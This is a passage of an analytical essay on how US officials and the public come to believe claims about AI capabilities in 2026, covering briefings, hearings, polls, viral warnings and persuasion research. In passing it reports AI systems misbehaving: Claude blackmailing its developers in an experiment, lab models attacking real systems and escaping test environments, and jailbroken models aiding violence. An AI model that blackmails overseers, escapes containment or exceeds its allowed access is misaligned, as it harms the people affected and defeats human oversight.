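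Besides the model's abilities, those who attended discussed how to keep America's lead in computing power and whether the federal agency for civilian cyber defence had access to Mythos, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee heard about Mythos from the general who runs the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA was reportedly already using the model, so its head could describe it without relying only on Anthropic. Anthropic had also briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

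Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, described a demonstration to Punchbowl News. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty accounts, "and then it went and did it". He was scared, and guessed that 95% of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on. But he didn't mention how closely the target resembled a real bank's defences or how often such attempts fail, and someone would need to know both to judge how far the demonstration should change their mind.

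The story also changed as people retold it. Punchbowl reported that "one unspecified model" had produced a plan to kidnap a lawmaker in 30 seconds, and Raw Story presented this as Anthropic's demonstration of its new technology. It may have been a different model. In April, committee members had attended a separate briefing on jailbroken models, whose safeguards users have bypassed. Members saw how such models could help with a school shooting or a bombing, and one called it "very scary". Another noted that most of what they had seen was easy to obtain. Some of the committee's alarm that spring was therefore about what older models could do without safeguards, and members could feel it without noticing that AI had improved.

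In July, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings were "pure hype" and helped it look more responsible than its rivals. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it had been showing legislators a draft AI safety bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic (2025) had also set up an advisory council of former senators and senior security officials, who presumably know how to reach the people now in office. An official who hears about AI's dangers from a company that also wants laws and government contracts has good reason to look for a second source, though none of this makes the demonstration false.

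### Hearings, staff and think tanks

At hearings, legislators listen to witnesses and question them in public. Committee leaders usually choose the witnesses, so they largely determine which views members hear. In June 2025, a House committee on competition with China heard from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an AI policy group. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes members asking about loss of control, automated AI research and an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had blackmailed its developers. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

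Beall was also a witness at the April 2026 roundtable. If two committees become worried after hearing the same person, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had become worried independently.

Staff condense all this for members who have little time, and so they help decide what matters. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), one senior House Democrat said it "would be a waste" to have staff learn a lot about AI if Congress created a special committee to do that work. The member would then be relying on the committee's judgement.

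Think tanks supply research, and their funders and their own priorities influence which questions they ask. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But a newsletter, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), quotes the report's lead author as saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. An official who read only the newsletter would get a very different idea of what the practitioners thought.

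### Outside evaluators

In IST's survey, many respondents said the government had no good way to test AI systems itself. One complained of dependence on "industry voices", and others said that policymakers struggled to tell hype from technical fact. Evaluators such as METR can help by telling officials how a model performed in tests that its maker didn't run. However, evaluators usually need the company's permission to see its internal systems, and the company may control what they can pass on.

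In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not provided information that members of Congress had requested, and asked about getting METR's findings in full. According to Anthropic, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. During those three months, Anthropic itself did not know about the incident, so members could not have learned of it from the company.

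### The press and the voters

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Several current employees publicly agreed. Members of Congress learned what these insiders believed from the same posts as everyone else. By 11 September, Solender reports, dozens of them had called for urgent action, and one Republican wanted a special session.

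Officials can learn from a post like this what some employees fear, but it provides little evidence about what AI can do. Journalists and social media users then determine how many people see it. This post didn't convince everyone who read it. The senior Democrat who hoped to spare staff the work said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, with only four working days left before the election.

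Voters tell officials what they worry about and what they have experienced. Pollsters, campaign staff and the most vocal constituents influence which complaints reach those officials. An elected official may respond to these worries without having a view on what AI can do. At the April roundtable, Dave Min, a California Democrat, said that people across the country would soon feel AI's effects and that he feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't prepare.

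The best historical evidence on whether officials' beliefs about AI follow the public's comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in spring 2023.

| Local elected officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Support regulating AI | 56% | 74% |
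| Republicans who support it | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who support it | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

The share of local officials expecting a negative impact from AI rose by 20 percentage points. Over roughly the same period, the share of American adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. The questions differ, and surveys a year apart can't show which group changed first. But if local officials had learned about AI well before the public, most of the change in their views should have come before this period. They may have followed their voters, or both groups may have reacted to ChatGPT and the news about it.

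Across the two surveys, 52% of local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Most didn't expect to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to study the subject.

### Officials who use AI themselves

Officials who use AI can see firsthand what it does, though the product they have and the tasks they give it limit what they learn. In a 2026 survey by the research firm Penta Group, six in ten federal policymakers and senior staff said they used AI at least once a day, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. By comparison, 24% of American adults told Pew in February that they used chatbots every day. Penta surveyed 2,060 people across Congress, the administration and federal agencies.

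Respondents' most common uses of AI were background research (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%). A legislative aide could use a chatbot for these tasks every day and learn how well it summarises a bill, but still not know whether Mythos can break into a bank's computer systems. The survey also combined policymakers with their senior staff, so members of Congress might use AI much less than respondents overall.

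AI may also influence officials' views on other subjects. The share of officials who said AI informed their perspective on a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, level with experts and web searches. When officials ask a chatbot about AI policy, its maker has some influence over the answer. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% vs. 57%) and less likely to say they didn't use it in their daily work (5% vs. 13%).

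A few legislators have done more than use the products. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. His training helps him check what companies tell him, but few members are likely to find the time for such study.

### The cryptography findings

The clearest case of officials learning before the public came in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public does not know how much earlier officials found out.

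The public first heard about these discoveries from the government on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had found problems with some cryptography now in use, but that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Readers had to work out why the switch was urgent if the threat was not immediate. One reasonable explanation is that replacing cryptography takes years and that spies can store encrypted messages now to read later.

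Anthropic had added to the confusion a few days earlier by publishing research that lowered confidence in lattice cryptography, on which some of the post-quantum standards rely. It had shown the research to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) could not yet tell whether the official warning concerned the lattice research. The joint statement three days later made clear that the warning was about something else.

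Some companies also knew the secret. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that the company had been briefed "on something" and told people not to underestimate it, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. He advised them to assume the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of encryption. The NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken or weakened either. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and saw no immediate threat. Technology companies supported the official call to upgrade encryption, according to PBS News (2026), in *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*. After a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets, the government and the laboratories coordinated their statements, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026),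 in *The world is not ending*.

People outside this circle couldn't check the finding, but they could see how insiders acted. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography to the first half of 2027. An order that President Trump had signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch. For their most important systems, the deadlines were 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures. Changing systems years ahead of plan is expensive, so it is better evidence of the companies' beliefs than another statement would have been.

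Officials had good reason to keep the details secret, since attackers could have used them. But secrecy also gave officials power over the research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". When only the companies and a few officials know what a model has done, hardly anyone else can judge whether the government's response is too strong or too weak.

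### Do officials learn before the public?

A small group in the executive branch clearly learned about the cryptographic weaknesses first, but the case of Mythos is less clear. The administration received a private briefing, while most members of Congress learned that the model existed when the public did, and those who saw a demonstration saw it weeks later. In September, members of Congress and the public read Coxon's warning at the same time.

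The term "elite" seems to cover people with very different access to information about AI. An NSA official may know about an ability months before it becomes public, while a legislator on an unrelated committee knows what the newspapers report. Classified briefings can widen this gap because attendees can't freely tell their colleagues what they heard. In the three-group model, elites who listen mainly to one another are slow to learn from insiders, and they have even fewer people to learn from if their informed colleagues can't speak.

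### How soon do officials expect AGI?

IST collected responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The respondents' median best guess was that AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains in 2032, and 80% expected this by 2035. Their median guess for AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains was 2038, though twenty said this would never happen.

LEAP's experts seemed far more cautious in spring 2026. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, their median date was 2050, 18 years after IST's, though LEAP's demanding definition may explain much of the gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but one of the two forecasts they cite is for "weakly general" AI, an easier target. These practitioners' dates for AGI are closer to those of company leaders than to those of LEAP's experts.

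The respondents are also an unusual group. IST recruited them through professional networks and personal recommendations, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Most (87%) had served in the US government, though some had left. People who think AI is unimportant had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the survey, even for $150. The results show that some experienced security officials expect AGI soon, but can't show that most do.

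In written comments, respondents broadly agreed that their colleagues in the national security community underestimate how fast AI is improving. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others thought that leaders overestimated what current systems could do and underestimated how hard it was to build them into military equipment. A leader could both overestimate current systems and underestimate how fast they will improve.

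Only 56 of the survey's 111 respondents gave a definite answer about both the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe and the highest chance they considered acceptable. IST reports that 61% of them, about 34 people, put the chance at or above their acceptable level.

### What officials say and what they believe

Most evidence about members of Congress comes from their public statements. For an analysis in January 2026, a researcher had one language model search for every member's statements on AI and another score how seriously each member took AGI. The models found no substantial statement from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About twenty members appeared to take AGI seriously. The published list has ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders, but those who sounded most worried about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats.

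The scores are rough, and some of the quotations are barely about AGI. One member made the list by calling AI probably "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century". LEAP's experts also most often choose "technology of the century", though many of them don't expect AGI for decades. At least two of the quotations come from the China committee's June 2025 hearing, where members were responding to Beall's testimony. A legislator can ask a good question about superintelligence because a witness raised the subject or an aide wrote the question.

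Silence is just as hard to interpret. A member who never mentions AGI may not have heard of it, may think it is nonsense, or may believe in it but be waiting for somebody else to speak first, as in Granovetter's model. Members can also keep scepticism private. The Democrat who doubted Coxon spoke only on condition of anonymity, in a week when dozens of colleagues were publicly demanding action.

Lawmakers' actions can also mislead observers about their beliefs. Some members privately objected to a special AI committee because it might take work from their own committees, a reason unrelated to what they think AI can do. Confidential surveys such as IST's avoid some of these problems because respondents have less to gain by pleasing voters or party leaders.

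Outsiders have even less access to what Chinese officials privately think. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the think tank Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

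The *Qiushi* essay's warning about shared danger didn't have to rely on evidence from American laboratories. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that WIRED had reported in August that one of China's most powerful models had also escaped containment. But China also wants influence over international AI rules, and such a warning supports its case for having a say. Because *Qiushi* is a party journal, the essay shows that party authorities were willing to let officials read and repeat this view. Officials who repeat it may believe it or may only be following the party line.

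## Do prominent voices change what the public believes?

Three public statements about AI got a lot of attention in 2026: an essay with more than 80 million reported views, a letter from over a thousand AI company employees, and an appeal by the heads of the leading laboratories. There is little evidence that any of them changed public beliefs. They were good tests of the last step in the simple account, in which an executive or a columnist announces that AI can do something new and the public comes to believe it. Research on persuasion going back to the 1940s suggests some reasons why they may have had little effect.

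### The two-step flow

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld studied how radio and newspapers affected votes in a presidential election. Interviewers visited a panel of 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet reported that only about 8% of the panel switched parties between May and October. On an average day, more people had talked about the election than had heard a campaign speech or read about the race in a newspaper.

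The researchers also asked people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked for their advice. They called those who said yes to either question opinion leaders. These people followed the campaign in the media more closely than others did. The researchers suggested that ideas often pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to less attentive people, a process that became known as the two-step flow.

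The Erie County study relied on people's own reports of their influence and couldn't trace an idea from one person to the next. A 1945 study in Decatur, Illinois, tried to fix this. Interviewers asked some 800 women to name the people who had influenced their recent choices in groceries, fashion, films and public affairs, then tried to find and interview those people. *Personal Influence* (Katz and Lazarsfeld, 1955) reported that the women often credited someone much like themselves and that the opinion leaders differed by subject. Young single women led on fashion, for example, and women with large families led on groceries.

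An opinion leader in this sense is someone people know and trust on one subject. For AI, that is more likely to be a cousin who writes software than the head of an AI lab. Lab heads might still matter a great deal, but mainly by giving people like the cousin something to discuss.

The two-step flow describes how people are persuaded better than it describes how they hear news. *Diffusion of Knowledge of the Major News Story* (Deutschmann and Danielson, 1960) found that most people first heard of big events directly from the media. Most people could therefore learn from a headline that company heads want to slow AI down, but still wait for the opinion of someone they know before deciding whether the company heads are right.

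### Do large cascades need influential people?

The two-step flow theory led many marketers to look for the few people who supposedly influence everyone else. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), Watts and Dodds tested this idea by simulating populations of 10,000 people on a computer. Each simulated person adopted an opinion once a large enough share of their contacts had. Watts and Dodds labelled the best-connected tenth "influentials" and compared the cascades they started with those started by average people.

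Influentials did start larger cascades, but in most conditions their advantage was modest, and it was often smaller than their advantage in number of contacts. The number of easily influenced people mattered more. Suppose everyone changes their mind once 20% of the people they listen to have changed theirs. Someone who listens to five people needs to hear the new opinion from only one of them, but someone who listens to fifty needs to hear it from ten. If enough easily influenced people are connected to one another, almost anyone can set off a large cascade, but if there are too few, even a very well-connected person will fail. Watts and Dodds compared this to a forest fire, whose size nobody would explain by how exceptional the spark was.

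These results come from a model with assumed rules of influence, and influentials played a larger role in some versions of it. Watts and Dodds modeled influence between ordinary people and left out media personalities, who can reach millions at once. Their work gives reason to doubt that whoever started a cascade caused it, but it doesn't show that famous people have no influence.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

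The political scientist John Zaller asked which members of the public a message changes. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that a person has to receive a message and then accept it, so

chance of change = chance of receiving × chance of accepting once received

People who follow the news closely receive more messages, but they are harder to persuade of anything that conflicts with their existing views, because they know more counterarguments and can better tell whether the speaker is on their side. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a warning that AI will soon transform office work.

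| Attention to AI news | Receive the warning | Accept it if received | Change their mind | Change if the warning is everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% | 48% |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| High | 90% | 15% | 14% | 15% |

In the first case, moderately attentive people change their beliefs the most. They hear the warning far more often than inattentive people and have fewer objections to it than people who follow AI closely. The last column assumes a more widespread warning, which reaches 60% of the least attentive group, 90% of the middle group and 98% of the most attentive group. The least attentive people then change the most. The most attentive change only slightly more than in the first case, because nearly all of them had already heard the warning.

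People who pay more attention aren't always less likely to accept a message. When prominent people of all parties agree, attentive people have no reason to resist and may change their views most, because they hear the message most often. When party leaders disagree, attentive supporters of each party follow their own side, and their views move further apart.

Zaller also argued that many people don't have a fixed opinion to give pollsters. They answer from whatever considerations come to mind, so a week of alarming headlines can change poll results without changing what people would say a month later.

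### "Something Big Is Happening"

On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, posted an essay of about 5,000 words on X, partly about perception lag. In a shortened version for Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he called the gap between public perception and reality "enormous" and said it was dangerous because it kept people from preparing. He conceded that people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and were unimpressed had been right at the time, but said most people were still judging AI by free versions, which he put at more than a year behind the paid ones.

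His evidence was mostly personal. He wrote that he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to find it finished, tested and usually perfect. He said lawyers, accountants and doctors were about to have the same experience, within one to five years according to the people building AI. He advised everyone to spend an hour a day experimenting with AI. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people still thought worries about a virus overseas were overblown.

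Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* gave an early count of 33 million views for Shumer's essay, and by 19 February Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, put it above 80 million. Fortune's editor in chief welcomed the essay, according to om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*. The conservative commentator Matt Walsh called it "a really good article" and told readers that AI would wipe out millions of jobs. But the Washington bureau chief of the Daily Wire, Walsh's outlet, mocked Shumer as a man who sells AI tools and says that the only way out is to buy them. The Daily Wire therefore gave no clear cue to conservatives who trusted it.

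One column on the essay, reproduced in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), opened by telling readers they probably didn't know Shumer's name. His success fits Watts and Dodds better than the idea that large cascades need a famous person to start them. The public was also ready for such a message. As Olson notes, shares in software and finance companies had just fallen sharply, and many people were trying new AI agents for themselves. Still, this is a single case, picked because it succeeded, and nobody counts the similar essays that hardly anyone read.

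### How critics answered the essay

Shumer's comparison with Covid annoyed even readers who agreed with much of the rest. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objected that infections followed a logistic curve, which must level off because there are only so many people to infect. This is true but doesn't answer Shumer, whose point was how late people notice a change, and a logistic curve looks exponential at the early stage he was describing.

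Coogan's other objection is stronger. A general alarm makes less sense for AI than it did for Covid, because almost anyone could catch the virus, while a surgeon or a teacher has little to fear from software that writes software, at least at first. Coogan agreed that it was time to talk to friends outside the industry, since many of them still judge AI by its invented facts and images of hands with six fingers. Chilson and Frazier (2026) argued that Shumer was right only that something big is happening in AI. They accepted that AI could do long and complex tasks, but objected that the reference to a deadly pandemic was bound to frighten people away from a tool that could help them. Shumer later said that he hadn't meant to scare anyone.

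Other critics criticized the evidence. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called the essay "weaponized hype" in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He complained that Shumer had cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they are based on a 50% success rate, and added that no AI system could reliably do every five-hour task that a person can. That was still true in May, when the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview was about three hours. But Marcus granted that something had changed recently and that people could leave the newest systems to work alone more often. He and Shumer disagreed mainly about how reliable the results were.

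Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, questioned whether other jobs would follow programming. Bad code often fails to run, and an agent can test its own code automatically, but there is no such test for a contract or a treatment plan. Kahn cited GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, whose automated grader agreed with human experts only 66% of the time, and inferred that an automatic check could be wrong in a third of cases. But the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the grader's disagreements with them reflect the subjectivity of the work more than flaws in the grader.

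Olson found no figures in the 4,783-word essay to show that AI would soon put millions of people out of work. She cited research that found no disruption in the labour market since ChatGPT, and a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without. These are good reasons to doubt a prediction of sudden job losses, but weaker evidence about what AI could do in February 2026, because METR had tested tools from early 2025 and employers can take years to use a new ability.

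Several critics suspected that AI had written the essay. The columnist Megan McArdle replied that if AI-written "word salad" could persuade so many people, readers should raise their estimate of how disruptive AI would be. Her inference is reasonable for persuasive writing, but the essay's popularity is little evidence of whether AI can do an accountant's job.

### Why 80 million views are not 80 million believers

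X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can produce several views. One reader, writing on om.co, saw the essay repeatedly in his feed, then started and stopped reading it a dozen times. He was sure that very few people had finished it. Kahn's article correctly reports the count as views, but its photo caption reads "more than 50 million people".

Only a small share of American adults may have read most of the essay. To use invented but plausible numbers, if each person accounted for four views on average, half of those people were American adults, and one in ten of them read most of the essay, then it had a million American readers, or about 0.4% of the country's adults. Even if all of them changed their minds, a national poll couldn't detect it. The essay could have had a larger effect only if its readers persuaded other people, as in the two-step flow. Shumer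 seems to have hoped for this, since he ended by asking readers to share the essay with someone they cared about.

In a YouGov poll taken soon afterwards, between 13 and 16 February, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 45% expected it to have a mostly negative effect on the economy. Neither result had changed significantly since September 2025, so a large, immediate effect on these beliefs is unlikely. But Shumer's main claim was about speed, and someone who had previously expected job losses in ten years and now expected them in two would have given the same answer both times.

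Comparing polls over longer periods doesn't help much to isolate the essay's effect. Gallup reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and opinion in Quinnipiac's polls also became more negative between April 2025 and March 2026. The essay was published during these periods, but there were also layoffs, new models and thousands of other articles. Pew Research Center (2026), however, found almost no change in concern between June 2025 and June 2026.

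### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its first 1,171 signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The statement said that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

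The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow it yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause." A story for a wider audience lost this distinction. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story on the website of the local television station ABC7 Los Angeles, described staff as urging the government to slow AI development. Anyone who read only the headline got a different message from the one the employees had signed.

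One signatory, the AI researcher John Schulman, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. An open letter can create it even if the letter persuades nobody. In Granovetter's threshold model, people who privately agree can all stay silent because each is waiting for others to speak first. A joint letter lets a thousand of them speak at once. The statement may therefore have been aimed mainly at other insiders and officials, and much less at the public.

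Any effect of the employees' letter on the public would be hard to isolate. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, so any change in opinion that summer could have come from that incident. The AI industry was also sending other messages. Days before the employees' letter, nearly every major technology company had signed a separate one asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief (2026).

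Polls on the speed of AI development don't help answer this either. Fewer Americans said "too fast" in September than in May, but different pollsters ran the two polls and worded the question differently.

### The company heads' appeal

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's warning about his former employer Anthropic and its rivals, Amodei (2026) went further than the July letter. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly posted their agreement. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the laboratories.

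Much of the public already favored a careful approach to AI before Amodei's essay. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach in December 2025, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. On 9 September, three days before the essay, the polling firm Data for Progress released a survey on a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely voters supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans. The question described the bill to respondents, many of whom had presumably never heard of it, so the result is better evidence of a general inclination than of a firm opinion.

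On the question of pace, company heads moved towards a view that most of the public already held, which reverses the order in the simple account. But wanting AI to slow down is different from believing that it can do a particular thing. Amodei was worried that AI would soon speed up its own development. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), was worried about a line of self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Both men could tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. If Amodei's essay persuaded some people that AI may soon improve itself, a poll question about pace would not reveal the change, because most of them would already have said that AI was moving too fast.

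Ortutay and Sanders report that in September, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. These figures can't show what the appeal changed, because the same questions have no earlier results.

Navigator's polls are more suggestive, because Republicans' opinion of AI dipped in September and recovered by early October. In between, President Trump publicly opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Zaller's model would explain this pattern well, since Republicans heard a frightening message from the industry and then heard a trusted leader reject it. But the September sample may have been unrepresentative.

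### Speakers who know the most and gain the most

People inside AI companies have seen systems that nobody else has, so their statements ought to be good evidence of what AI can do. But they also profit when investors and customers think AI is powerful, and strict rules could hurt their smaller rivals more than they hurt them. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending regulation to a company's advantage).

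The public seems to share some of this suspicion. In March 2026, only 5% of American adults said that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The share who disagreed rose from 37% to 47% in a year, as fewer people said they didn't know enough to judge.

Bayes' rule shows how much a speaker's motive should matter. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon improve too fast for anyone to control. She hears the head of an AI company warn of this. She thinks he would be 60% likely to give the warning if it were true and 40% likely if it were false, since it also advertises his product. Her estimate should rise to 27%. Now suppose the warning came instead from an employee who gave up a valuable job to make it. She thinks the chance of an employee doing this is 10% if the claim is true and 2% if it is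 false. Her estimate should rise from 20% to 56%, even though employees rarely resign in either case. The 2% allows for employees who are sincere but wrong.

Counting signatures is a poor way to weigh the July letter. If each of the 1,171 names were independent evidence that multiplied the odds by only 1.1, together they would multiply the odds by a 49-digit number. The names clearly aren't independent, because many of the signatories work together and read and discuss the same internal results. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agreement between bitter rivals deserves more weight than the number of names, though rivals can still share interests as an industry.

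Actions that hurt a company's own business are harder to dismiss as marketing. Altman said the July security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, which delays the product the company depends on. A proposal for everyone to slow down together is a smaller sacrifice for the speaker, because competitors can't use the slowdown to get ahead. The signatories said no company could risk slowing down alone. This may well be true, but it means outsiders can't test the signatories' sincerity by waiting for one of them to stop.

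Knowledge of one subject doesn't automatically transfer to another. A laboratory scientist can report what a model did in a test last week better than anyone outside the lab, but may know very little about how law firms hire. Shumer's account of his own Monday at work was better evidence than his forecast for lawyers. Sceptics have motives too. The om.co piece points out that Shumer's critics were also selling a book, a newsletter or a reputation.

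### What happens when researchers control the message

Experiments separate the effect of a message from that of other news by assigning messages at random. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) report an experiment from March and April 2024 in which 1,491 American adults read three short texts, one each about language, medicine and personal relationships. Half read about AI advances and half about scientific advances that didn't involve AI. After each text, participants rated their trust in the advance on a five-point scale.

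| Subject | AI text | Text without AI | Difference in trust for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language from rhythm | −0.75 standard deviations |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Relationships | Romance with chatbots such as Replika | Brain chemistry in romantic love | −1.22 |

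Measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely answers are spread, the gap in medicine was fairly small and the other two were large. In medicine the gap was close to zero among men and about 0.35 standard deviations among women. People's feelings about the texts accounted for much of the difference. Lower excitement was the largest factor in medicine, and fear was the largest in language. These explanations are less certain than the gaps because Nikolova and Angrisani randomly assigned the texts but not the feelings.

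The experiment doesn't show that reading about AI makes people trust it less, because everyone read something and so there was no baseline for trust in AI. The texts also differed in more than whether they involved AI. For example, trusting a finding about oxytocin means believing some scientists, while trusting Replika might mean relying on a commercial product for love. The medical texts were the most closely matched, and they also had the smallest gap in trust.

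Trust is also different from a belief about what AI can do. Someone could learn from the first text that GPT-4 translates far better than they had thought, and trust it less for that reason. The researchers asked participants about benefits to humanity, understanding, fear and excitement as well, but not about what they thought AI could do.

Nikolova and Angrisani found no sign that the effect depended on how much people already knew about AI or science. But they had made sure that everyone received the message, which is the first step in Zaller's account. Outside an experiment, most inattentive people never see the message, so effects in the laboratory will usually be larger than effects on the public.

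Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings more directly in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. So warnings can raise concern, at least for as long as a survey lasts, but this doesn't establish that they change beliefs about what AI can do.

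The best evidence on how expert consensus affects public belief comes from subjects other than AI. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022). Telling people that scientists agree raised their estimate of that agreement by about 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the facts by only about 0.12. The effect could be smaller for AI, because an honest message would have to say how much experts disagree about AI's future.

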